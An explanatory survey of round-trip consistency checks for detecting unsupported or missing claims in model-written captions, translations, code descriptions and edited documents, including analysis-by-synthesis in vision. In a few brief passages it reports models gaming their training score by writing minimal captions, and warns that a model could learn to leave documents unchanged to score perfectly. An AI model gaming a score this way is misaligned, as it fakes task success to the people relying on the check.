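# Round-trip consistency checks for detecting unsupported claims in model-generated descriptions

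## What is a round-trip check, and what does it compare?

A round-trip check tests a description written by a model. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the thing described. The check then compares the rebuilt version with the original and gives a score. Translators have long used a similar method, called back-translation, in which they translate a translation back into the original language. The most familiar use today is on image captions, where one model describes a photograph, another generates a picture from the caption, and the two pictures should look alike. Since 2026, researchers have also run the check on natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that describe a language model's internal activity in words and then reconstruct the activity from those words.

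Such a test is needed because models often write fluently about things that are not there. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the usual term for this, hallucination, and defines it for vision-language models (models that take images and text and write text) as text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. Early work looked only at objects. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), the caption is "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but a model that predicted objects from the image alone listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, and no fork. Later work added wrong colours, counts and relations between objects.

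Better models make fewer such errors, but they also write longer captions. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 caption sentences and found an error in 26.6% of those from ShareGPT, an older captioner, and in 6.5% of those from GPT-5. At the GPT-5 rate, a ten-sentence caption would contain at least one error about half the time, if errors fell independently. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted whole captions with errors instead of sentences. The captions were written by Gemini-3-Pro and were mostly around 200 words long. Annotators found at least one error in 26% of the captions for nature photographs and in 90% of those for posters.

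A round-trip check needs only the image itself as its standard, so it works without a reference caption known to be correct. Such captions are usually unavailable, and collecting them at scale is expensive. The annotation firm that Wang and colleagues hired charged 12 yuan for a caption that proved correct and 17 for one with errors, which is affordable for a thousand images but not for a billion. Human captions are also a poor standard. In *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that people describe the same image in very different styles and leave things out. In one of their examples, the human captions omit the colour and position of a white dog, so a model that described these details correctly would get no credit for them.

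### The three steps

The *source*, x, is the original thing being described, which may be an image, a text, a program or a vector of internal activity. The check runs as follows.

1. A *describer*, D, writes a description of the source: z = D(x).
2. A *generator*, G, which has access to z but not to x, builds a new version of the source: G(z).
3. A *comparator*, s, measures how close the new version is to the old one: s(x, G(z)). This number is the *round-trip score*.

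In *CycleCap*, Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as Sim(x, G(F(x))), where F is the captioning model, and use it to train captioners on images alone. Much of the literature calls the property "cycle consistency".

As a running example, suppose the describer captions a photograph of a dog on a sofa "a dog on a sofa beside a red ball", though there is no ball. The caption contains several *claims*, statements that can each be true or false on their own: there is a dog, there is a sofa, the dog is on the sofa, there is a ball, the ball is red, and the ball is beside the dog. The photograph supports the first three claims but not the three about the ball, which are therefore *unsupported*.

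A round-trip check draws a picture from the caption because, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *RICO*, an image and a sentence are different kinds of thing, and a discrepancy is easier to find between two images. Cui and colleagues argue that CLIPScore, the best-known automatic measure of image-text similarity, can confuse counts and spatial relations because it rests on one overall similarity. Of the many ways to compare two images, they use three. They measure differences pixel by pixel, compare the vectors that an image encoder assigns to each image, and match the objects in one image with those in the other, including where they stand and how far away they are. How close the new image is to the source depends on which comparison is used. If the generator draws the right dog facing the wrong way, for example, the pixels differ a great deal, but the encoder's vectors may hardly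 differ at all.

Image generators involve chance, so the same caption gives a different picture on each run. *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates four pictures per caption and combines the scores, while Krestenitis and colleagues fix the random seed for each image.

### Leaving something out and adding something false

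A description can omit what is in the source or add what is not. In *RICO*, Wang and colleagues call a caption "lossy" if something in the image has no counterpart in the text, and "biased" if something in the text has no counterpart in the image. *Completeness* is the share of the source's content that the description covers, and *support* is the share of the description's claims that the source confirms. The two measures are independent. Suppose the photograph holds just three facts (a dog, a sofa, and the dog being on the sofa). The caption with the ball covers all three, so its completeness is 3/3, but only three of its six claims are true, so its support is 3/6. The caption "a dog" has a support of 1/1 and a completeness of 1/3.

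The round-trip score is one number, so it cannot show both fractions. The two faults also tend to look the same in pictures, because a text-to-image model has to fill in what the caption leaves out. Given only "a dog", it has to put the dog somewhere, and if it draws a lawn, the rebuilt picture contains grass that the photograph lacks. The omission has added something to the picture, as a false claim would. A comparator that finds something extra in G(z) therefore cannot tell from the two pictures alone whether the describer invented the ball or omitted the sofa.

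This matters in training because a model learns to exploit any flaw the score doesn't penalize. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model was shown the image and gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, which the captioner learned to raise. On 160 images with human-checked captions, false claims fell quickly, but missing facts rose as the captions became shorter. The judge was not a round-trip check, but the problem came from using a single score, which a round-trip check also produces.

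A round-trip check seems to discourage omissions more effectively than false claims. Kim and colleagues trained a captioner, InstructBLIP, with a reward that combined whole-picture similarity with separate penalties for particular false words. Before this training, the model made 2.42 false claims per caption, as counted by GPT-4V. Training with whole-picture similarity alone reduced this only to 2.26, while the full reward reduced it to 1.49. When Kim and colleagues kept the penalties but dropped whole-picture similarity, the model began writing minimal captions, which avoided penalties by mentioning almost nothing.

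The balance also depends on the measure of similarity between the images. Krestenitis and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2-VL-2B three times, changing only that measure. They then measured how many of the objects in an image each version's captions covered, and how well each version avoided hallucination when answering questions about a separate set of 96 images.

| Comparator used in training | Object coverage (0–100) | Hallucination benchmark (0–6, higher is better) |
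|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.10 | 3.63 |
| LPIPS (mainly structure) | 74.21 | 3.49 |
| CLIP (image embeddings) | 73.96 | 3.94 |
| DreamSim (appearance and meaning) | 76.94 | 3.71 |

With LPIPS, coverage rose but the hallucination result got worse. DreamSim gave the largest gain in coverage, and CLIP gave the largest improvement on hallucination. The benchmark tests answers to questions rather than captions, and a shift of 0.14 on 96 images is small, so any single row is weak evidence. Still, changing the comparator noticeably changed the mix of completeness and support that the check rewarded.

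### What the generator does with the ball

If the generator draws the ball in the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a red ball", the rebuilt picture has a red disc that the photograph lacks, and the score falls because the caption mentions a ball that isn't in the photograph. Kim and colleagues give a real example, in which LLaVA, an open vision-language model, described an elderly man in a suit on a porch as holding a tennis racket. An object detector found a racket in the rebuilt picture and none in the original, so the term "tennis racket" received the full penalty of −1. This check was specific to the racket. A score for the whole picture might have changed very little, since a racket, like a ball, takes up a small part of it.

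Suppose instead that the generator leaves out the invented ball. It draws a dog on a sofa, the picture closely resembles the photograph, and the score is high, so the caption passes despite its false claim. An ordinary length limit can cause this. Text-to-image models that rely on the CLIP text encoder accept at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which led Wang and colleagues, in *RICO*, to choose a generator with a different encoder. If a generator cuts off a 200-word caption at 77 tokens, a ball invented in the last sentence has no effect on the picture.

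Or suppose the generator draws the ball as the caption describes but makes the sofa brown leather, when the one in the photograph is grey cloth. The score drops a long way because the sofa fills half the picture. Someone who takes the low score as a sign of a false claim will be right only by luck, because the accurate caption "a dog on a sofa" could have led to the same brown sofa and nearly the same low score.

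A failed round trip does not show which step went wrong. The describer may have written something false, or something true but imprecise. "A sofa" fits brown leather as well as grey cloth, and "beside a red ball" could mean that the ball is on the cushion next to the dog or on the floor next to the sofa. In *RICO*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two pictures and revise the caption, with instructions to correct errors and rewrite ambiguous wording that might have caused a wrong reconstruction. The generator may also have produced the wrong picture from a good caption, or the comparator may have misjudged two pictures that match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an error in their system's image generator, object detector or similarity model can spread to the final result.

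Drawing several pictures from the same caption helps a little in telling which details came from the caption and which the generator added. If the sofa changes colour from one picture to the next, the caption probably didn't specify the colour. If a red ball appears in all four, it probably came from the caption. But if the generator always draws sofas in brown leather, that detail will also appear in every picture and will wrongly seem to have come from the caption.

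A passed round trip also does not show that every claim was used. Let z′ be the caption without the ball. If the generator draws the same picture from both captions, so that G(z) = G(z′), then s(x, G(z)) = s(x, G(z′)) for any photograph x. The words "beside a red ball" then have no effect on the score, whether or not the photograph contains a ball. The same is true if the generator draws the ball but the comparator fails to register it. The check tests a claim only if the claim changes the rebuilt version and that change moves the score. A high score for the whole caption does not establish either condition for the ball.

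### Judge models and repeated sampling

One simpler way to look for unsupported claims is to show a judge model the photograph and the caption and ask whether they agree. A judge needs no generator and can check claims one at a time, which a round-trip score does not do. But it has to find errors by looking at the photograph, and it may do that no better than the model that wrote the caption. Saito and colleagues measured how reliably judges rank correct sentences above incorrect ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 79.8 over eight captioners but scored only 54.2 on its own captions. Some of that drop came from the captions, which were hard for every judge (none exceeded 62.2 on them), but GPT-5 also scored lower on its own captions (69.8) than Gemini-3-Pro did on the same ones (75.8). Judges also tended to pass sentences near the start of a caption whether or not they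 were correct. Pinpointing the wrong words is harder still. On the real errors that Wang and colleagues collected for *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview scored 0.12 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, against 0.66 on errors inserted deliberately. These were models of early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. In a round trip, a generator tries to act on the caption instead of judging it, and because it never has the photograph, it cannot silently correct the caption by looking.

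The other common method is to ask the same model several times and see whether its answers agree. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker et al., 2025) describes two versions: SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the same prompt, and SAC³ also rewords the question. The paper's own method picks out the key facts in an answer and asks a new question about each. For example, one answer said that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked again about the years, the model answered 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposed the error. These methods compare answers only with each other, so if nine captions out of ten mention a red ball that isn't in the photograph, the captions still largely agree. A round-trip check always includes the photograph in the comparison. The paper also mentions InterrogateLLM, which combines elements of both approaches by working backwards from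 a model's answer to see whether it can recover the original question. Its round trip starts from a question instead of a photograph and uses only text.

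## What do round trips through text and code reveal?

Round trips through text are older than those through pictures. In back-translation, the first translator acts as the describer, and the second acts as the generator by translating the result back into the original language. The comparator is a reader who checks the back-translation against the original. A translation, like a caption, can contain unsupported claims, as when a sentence about food becomes one about hunger.

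### Back-translation in survey research

Psychologists who use one questionnaire in several countries need it to mean the same thing everywhere, but they often cannot read the translations. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) described a procedure that became standard. One bilingual person translates the questionnaire, and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. A reader then marks every difference between the original and the back-translation that could change the meaning, and the researcher goes over these with the translators. Brislin studied the method with 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who translated or back-translated six essays. Between them, the students spoke ten languages besides English.

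Brislin warned that a back-translation can match the original even when the translation in between is bad, and gave three reasons. First, the two translators may share a rule for words that are not really equivalent. If both always exchange "friend" and "amigo", the back-translation will read "friend" whatever "amigo" means to the people answering the questionnaire. Models that learned from similar data can also share such rules. Second, the back-translator may work out what the first translator evidently meant by a poor translation and write that instead. Third, the first translator may have kept the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but hard to follow for someone who speaks only the target language.

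In Brislin's own data, errors found through back-translation were only loosely related to errors in the translation. One set of readers counted errors by comparing the back-translation with the original, and bilingual readers counted errors in the translation itself. The two counts correlated at 0.58, so each explained only about a third of the variation in the other. Brislin also had some people answer questions about an essay from its translation and others from its back-translation. The two groups' mistakes correlated at only 0.30, though he suspected that the questions were too easy to separate good translations from poor ones.

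### Machine translation

When free translation websites appeared, many people tested them by translating a sentence into another language and back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, checked whether this test works. He ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five online systems and back, and scored both the outward and return translations. One measure was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference. The reference was a human translation for the outward direction and the original text for the return. If the test worked, systems with good outward scores would also have good return scores. Over the 20 pairs of scores, the correlation was −0.04 with BLEU and 0.61 with an F-score, which combines precision and recall. Somers considered even 0.61 far too weak for choosing a system.

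In a second experiment, he tested one system on three easy texts (a children's story, weather forecasts and tourist phrases) and three hard ones. The outward BLEU scores separated the easy texts from the hard ones, but the round-trip scores did not. The correlations were −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score, on only six texts.

Somers traced the failure to how those systems handled sentences they could not analyse. They translated them word by word, and a word swapped for its dictionary equivalent tends to come back as the same word. Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then turned that back into a perfect "tit for tat". The scoring method added to the problem. One back-translated sentence was gibberish but kept about two thirds of the original's words, and it scored 0.59 out of 1 on BLEU. Somers acknowledged that both his measures reward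 matching vocabulary whether or not the result makes sense, and he wanted to repeat the work with human judges. His result is therefore strong evidence against round trips scored by word overlap, but weaker evidence against round trips in general.

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, reopened the question for neural translation systems. They objected that BLEU also penalizes harmless paraphrases and replaced it with measures that compare meaning. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, take this and similar work as evidence that neural systems no longer have the copying problem. They tested current language models on round trips through seven languages and had a judge model deduct points for errors. For six model configurations, the ranking correlated at 0.94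 with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With six items and no ties, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, which is close agreement but on very few models.

The agreement is also about models rather than single translations. A model that translates well will usually do well on round trips too, so average scores on the two can agree even if the check often misjudges individual texts.

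Skorobogat and colleagues also tested 60 sentences chosen to be hard to translate, such as those with idioms or ambiguous words, and sent each through eight chains of four languages before returning to English. On reading the output, they found that stronger models often kept an awkward phrase awkward on the way back, because they were told to translate faithfully. This partly answers Brislin's worry about a back-translator who repairs the text. It does not help with "tit for tat", where a faithful word-for-word back-translation restores the original. Idioms were the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 35%, so the check caught many failures. But the scores are based only on the original and final English, so we can't tell from them how many passing sentences were badly translated along the way.

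Round-trip translation remains in use largely because it is practical. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, uses it because human raters could not keep up with every new model, while judge models can reliably compare English with English. One limitation the paper lists is that the score combines the quality of the translation out of English with that of the translation back.

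### Rebuilding a question from its answer

A language model's answer to a factual question often has no source document to check it against, so *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda and colleagues, 2024) treats the question as the source. The original prompt contains several example questions with their answers, followed by the real question. After the model has answered, the method puts each example answer before its question and adds the new answer at the end. The same model, a different one or a group of models then writes a question to fit the new answer, and the method compares the rebuilt questions with the original.

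If a model is asked who starred in one film and lists the cast of another, working back from that list should lead to a question about the other film, and the mismatch exposes the error. The check can miss an error when the answer restates the question. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" leads back to "What is the capital of Australia?" because the question can be rebuilt without the word "Sydney". The check can also reject a correct answer that contains too little information. "1969" fits many questions, although the examples in the prompt narrow them down.

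The method of Gupta and colleagues, which asks a new question about each key fact, would handle the Australian case better because it rebuilds the fact instead of the question. A new answer of "Canberra" would reveal the mistake. If the new answer agrees with the old one, a second step checks the model's confidence and still treats the fact as suspect if the model's five most likely next words (or pieces of words) had nearly equal probabilities.

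Gupta and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, their method scored 0.73, 0.83 and 0.66 on three sets of questions. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, which resamples whole answers, scored 0.76, 0.86 and 0.54. On biographies written by GPT-3, the two methods scored 0.86 and 0.92 respectively. Regenerating single facts therefore worked about as well as resampling whole answers, with fewer calls to the model. The scores are a poor guide to absolute accuracy, because random guessing would earn a score equal to the share of wrong answers in the data. The method will also miss errors that come from a firm association in the model, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

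### Tables and edited documents

A program can compare two tables cell by cell, which seems easier than checking prose, but the mismatches don't reliably identify unsupported claims. Suppose a table gives quarterly sales of 40, 42, 41 and 48, and a summary reads, "Sales rose every quarter, from 40 to 48, thanks to a new warehouse." A generator rebuilding the table from this summary has to invent a rising series, perhaps 40, 43, 45 and 48. The third-quarter figure is wrong partly because the summary falsely claimed a steady rise, but the second-quarter figure is wrong only because the summary left it out. The warehouse may also be invented, but no cell corresponds to it, so comparing the tables cannot test that claim.

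If the intermediate text is supposed to keep everything, leaving something out is an error. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built such a test in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, where a model edits a document and then reverses the edit. In one task, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. Each step runs in a new session, so the model has no memory of the original. Any difference between the final document and the original is a mistake.

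Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparator for each of 52 kinds of document. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them one by one. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, while rewriting the amount as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General-purpose similarity measures were poor substitutes for these comparators. Even GPT-5.4's ratings as a judge explained no more than a quarter of the variation in the comparators' scores.

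The experiment put 19 models through ten consecutive round trips. The three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, all from early 2026) averaged about 95% after one round trip and 75% after ten. Models with similar scores after one trip could differ widely after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. About 80% of the decline came from occasional round trips that each lost at least ten points.

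Laban and colleagues could separate missing content from altered content because the comparators count the parts of a document. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while frontier models mainly corrupted it, leaving documents that looked complete but contained errors. In the terms used for captions, the stronger models had more trouble with support than with completeness.

A perfect score does not prove that the first edit was right. A model that failed to split the ledger and then returned it unchanged would also score perfectly. Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the edits, and they warn that a model trained on this score could learn to leave documents unchanged.

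Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) made almost no errors over ten round trips. This result is better evidence of the models' skill with code than of how well the check works, but code also has an advantage for the check.

### Why code is the favourable case

Brislin had already tried comparing what people do with a text instead of how it reads. Students translated instructions for assembling a picture from blue and green paper into three Pacific languages. Thirty people then followed the instructions, half of them in English and half in their own language. No group averaged more than 0.4 mistakes out of a possible eight, so the translations worked, even though one of the languages, Palauan, uses the same word for blue and green.

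With code, a computer can follow the instructions. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses the following procedure.

1. A model describes a few lines of a program in at most 128 characters.
2. The researchers delete those lines and put the description in their place.
3. The model, which still sees the surrounding code, writes new lines from the description.
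4. The project's unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results, decide whether the new version passes.

The score is the average over several descriptions y of the original code x, and over the programs x̂ rebuilt from each:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / N_f N_b) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

Here N_f is the number of descriptions, N_b is the number of programs rebuilt from each, and sim is 1 if the rebuilt program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and rebuilt one program from each.

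Most text comparators measure similarity in wording, so they can miss a small error in a long passage that is otherwise the same. This happened when Allamanis and colleagues had two models describe and then recreate 1,000 code edits. They had no tests for the edits, so they compared the text. Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of the edits exactly and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 only 5.2%, but their BLEU scores were close, at 73.7 and 72.3, because most of the code in an edit stays the same. Unit tests check behavior rather than wording, so two programs that look nothing alike can both pass if they behave alike, and a single wrong character causes a failure if a test reaches it.

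One of their examples concerns a function that skips items it has seen recently. Gemini Pro described part of it three times. One description left out a condition, and the code rebuilt from it failed the tests. Another falsely referred to the newest item in a list instead of the oldest, and its code failed too. The third led to code that differed from the original but had the same effect, so it passed, and the score was 1/3. The tests caught both the omission and the false claim, but a failed test does not show which kind of error a description contains.

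On two standard programming benchmarks, the round-trip scores of seven models correlated at 0.96 with their ordinary scores. As with translation, this shows that the check ranks models well, but not how often a false description passes. Allamanis and colleagues use a more direct measure, the *lift*, which is how much the score falls when they replace the description with the uninformative "TODO: Implement." These are their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with the middle column calculated from the other two. The models are now only of historical interest.

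| Model | Pass rate with description | Pass rate without description | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

Most of Gemini Nano 2's score did not depend on its descriptions. The generator could often infer the code from the surrounding context, such as a function named "is_palindrome". A false description may then pass the check because the generator does not use it.

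Tests also miss a lot. Allamanis and colleagues took stretches of code from open-source projects, choosing only lines that the projects' tests covered. For about 40% of these stretches, deleting the code changed no test result. They excluded those stretches from the experiment because any description of them, true or false, could have passed.

A small example shows both what running the code catches and what it misses. This function gives the cost of shipping an order:

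```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the description reads "Shipping costs 5. Orders over 50 ship free." The second sentence is false because the original function also ships an order of exactly 50 for free. A generator that follows the description will write `total > 50`, and the new function will charge 5 for an order of 50, so a test on that order will fail. If the tests cover only orders of 20 and 80, the two functions give the same results and the error goes undetected.

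Now suppose the description reads: "Shipping costs 5, and orders of 50 or more ship free. The total includes tax." The last sentence is false, because the rest of the program passes in the total before tax. But the function itself doesn't handle tax, so the generator still reproduces the original code, which passes every test. More tests of the function would not help, because the claim is about which total the function receives, not what the function does with it. A programmer who believed the description could still set the free-shipping threshold wrongly.

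## How does analysis by synthesis in vision test an interpretation of an image?

The checks described so far test a finished description. *Analysis by synthesis*, a much older theory, holds that perception itself includes a similar test. On this theory, a perceiver guesses what could have caused an image, works out what that cause would look like, and keeps or revises the guess depending on how well the result matches the image. The theory also includes a formula for how much a good or bad match should change confidence in an interpretation.

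### From speech to photographs

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in 1867 that the brain has to infer what caused the signals from the senses. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the brain cannot tell from the image alone which one is there. Helmholtz called this process unconscious inference because people notice its result but not its steps.

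Speech researchers turned the idea into a working procedure around 1960. Most linguists then accepted the account, summarized by Morris Halle, that a listener cuts an utterance into segments and identifies each one from a remembered list of speech sounds. The analyser in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques* (Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues, 1961) instead synthesized a series of spectra, which show how a sound's energy is spread over its frequencies, and compared each with the spectrum of real speech. Stevens and Halle ran the method on an early computer, the TX-0, to measure the resonances that distinguish vowels. In *Speech recognition*, Halle and Stevens (1962) then proposed recognizing whole sequences of speech sounds the same way, by generating patterns until one gave the best match.

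The mathematician Ulf Grenander later developed a general version called pattern theory, in which simple parts combine under rules to produce complex patterns. Analysing a pattern means finding the parts and rules that produced it. Yuille and Kersten applied this approach to ordinary photographs in *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006). Their loop runs roughly as follows.

1. **Proposal.** Fast detectors pick out edges and typical shapes, and suggest objects that might be present.
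2. **Synthesis.** A model of each suggested object generates the features that the object would produce.
3. **Comparison.** The system compares those features with the image.
4. **Revision.** The system drops suggestions that fit badly, adds or reshapes others, and tests again.

In one example, the edges in an image could belong to an E, an F or a set of parallel bars. The F is chosen because it accounts for almost all of the edges. In another, the detectors find a face in the bark of a tree, but the synthesis stage rejects it because a model of the tree explains that part of the photograph better. Both examples compare competing interpretations, whereas a round-trip check on a caption usually scores only one description.

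Some proposals don't go through the whole loop. People recognize some objects too quickly for feedback to be involved, and Yuille and Kersten accept that a strong enough proposal can stand without verification. This saves time, but a strong proposal that is wrong may never be tested.

### The formula

The theory weighs rival interpretations with Bayes' rule:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

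The *prior*, p(scene), is how probable the scene was before seeing the image. The *likelihood*, p(image | scene), is how probable the image would be if the scene were real. Multiplying the two for each possible scene and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, p(scene | image), which is how probable the scene is given the image.

Suppose a dim photograph shows a dark shape on a sofa, which could be a dog or a dark cushion. Dogs often lie on this sofa, so "dog" has a prior of 0.7 and "dark cushion" 0.3. But the shape has no visible ears or legs. A dog would produce such an image with probability 0.02, and a cushion with probability 0.10. The products are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for the dog and 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 for the cushion. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.32 for the dog and 0.68 for the cushion, so the image has reversed the initial guess. (The probability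 of any exact photograph is far smaller than these figures, but only the ratio between the likelihoods matters.)

Now keep the image the same and change only the prior.

| Prior for "dog" | Dog: prior × likelihood | Cushion: prior × likelihood | Posterior for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0140 | 0.0300 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0010 | 0.95 |

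The image is five times as probable under "cushion" in every row, yet "dog" wins whenever its prior is above 5/6. If the object is a cushion, a strong prior has preserved a false interpretation despite the evidence in the image. The reasoning is still sound if the prior is right. If 95% of the dark shapes on a sofa are dogs, "dog" is the best answer for this photograph. Problems arise when the prior was learned elsewhere, for instance from photographs in which dogs on sofas are common and dark cushions are rarely mentioned.

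More evidence can overcome a strong prior. With a prior of 0.95, a second independent photograph with the same likelihoods would lower the posterior for "dog" from 0.79 to 0.43. With a prior of 0.99, it would take three such photographs in total to bring the posterior below 0.5. Scoring the same photograph again provides no new evidence, so it should not change the posterior.

Expectation also helps people see what is really there. Yuille and Kersten mention a well-known picture of a Dalmatian that looks at first like scattered black blotches. People new to it take a long time to find the dog, while those who know there is one see it at once.

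The formula compares only the scenes that someone has proposed. If the dark shape is a cat and nobody has proposed a cat, the dog and the cushion still share all the probability, even if both fit the image badly.

### Scoring the real image or drawing a new one

There are two ways to test a description with a generator. One is to generate a new image from the description, as in the caption checks described earlier. The other is to estimate the likelihood of the source image, which is the probability that the generator would produce that exact image from the description. The two methods can disagree about the same caption.

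Take the photograph of a dog on a grey sofa, with no ball. Suppose that a generator given "a dog on a sofa" makes the sofa brown 80% of the time and grey 20%, and that it adds a ball in 2% of its pictures. When the caption continues "beside a red ball", it draws a ball 90% of the time. If sofa colour and ball are independent and nothing else matters, the likelihoods are:

- "a dog on a sofa": 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196
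- "a dog on a sofa beside a red ball": 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020

The photograph is about ten times as probable under the true caption as under the other. The missing sofa colour lowers both likelihoods by the same factor, 0.20, so this factor cancels in their ratio.

Drawing one picture from each caption is much noisier. In 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), the true caption leads to a brown sofa and the false one to a grey sofa. The sofa fills half the picture and the ball very little, so in most of these pairs a whole-picture comparator will score the false caption higher. Using the same random seed for both captions or averaging over many pictures can reduce this noise.

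Likelihood scoring requires a generator that can assign at least an approximate probability to a given image, but many image generators only output pictures. It also doesn't help with a claim that has no effect on the generator, because the image's likelihood is then the same with or without the claim.

### One generative model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a small working version of analysis by synthesis for handwritten digits. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool with slight, deliberately chosen pixel changes. Schott and colleagues hoped that a classifier that had to account for the whole digit would be harder to mislead.

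One program classifies handwritten digits using ten generative models, one trained for each digit. Each model turns a short list of numbers, which controls features of the handwriting, into an image. To classify a new image, the program searches each model for the list that reproduces the image most closely. It tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one in 50 small steps. It then scores each digit by an approximate likelihood. The score is lower when the squared difference between the redrawn image and the real one is larger, and when the list is unusual for that digit. The program chooses the digit with the highest score.

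They then attacked several classifiers with many methods and recorded the smallest change that fooled each one on a typical image. They measured the size of a change in three ways. A classifier is more robust if fooling it takes a larger change.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Overall change | Largest change to any pixel (0–1) | Number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
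| Best earlier defence | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| One model per digit | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

One of Schott and colleagues' two versions of the model did best on each measure, but neither did best on all of them. The images that fooled the models often looked to people like something between two digits, so the mistakes made sense. Schott and colleagues warn that the models may look safer than they are because their design blocks some standard attacks, so they also wrote an attack specifically against this design.

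Schott and colleagues also dealt with images that fit none of the candidate interpretations. Standard networks can be highly confident that meaningless noise is a "1". Schott and colleagues' program adds a constant to every digit's score before rescaling, so that when no digit fits well, all ten come out about equally probable.

The approach did not carry over to ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was only 54% in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The approach also needs a separate model for every category, so it cannot check free text. Later work has relied on text-to-image models, and a single such model accepts any description.

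### Diffusion models as classifiers

Most of that work uses diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise. During training, the model receives a caption and an image mixed with random noise, and predicts the noise. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses this training task to classify images.

1. Mix the real image x with random noise ε to get a noisy image x_t, where t sets the amount of noise.
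2. Give the model the noisy image and one label c, and have it predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the model's prediction.
4. Repeat with other noise and other values of t, and average the errors.
5. Do the same for every label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The negative of the average error approximates the logarithm of p(image | label), up to a constant. The error depends far more on which noise was drawn than on the label, so Li and colleagues reuse the same noise for every label and compare the differences between the errors. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, the gap between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less across noise draws than either error alone. The sofa colour cancelled in the example above for the same reason.

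The generator receives a noisy copy of the source as well as the label, so this is not a strict round trip. It can presumably recover most of the image without the label when there is little noise, but a lot of noise leaves hardly any of the image to test. When Li and colleagues used a single noise level to recognize pet breeds, a middle level worked best.

With Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open text-to-image model, the method correctly classified 61.4% of a sample of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text, reached 76.8%. The diffusion model outperformed OpenCLIP on Winoground, a test much closer to caption checking. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and a model must choose the right caption for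 both images. The diffusion model scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP 33.0%. Guessing would give 25%, and people reach 89.5%. On items where only the relation between the objects changed, the diffusion model scored 29.2%, barely above chance.

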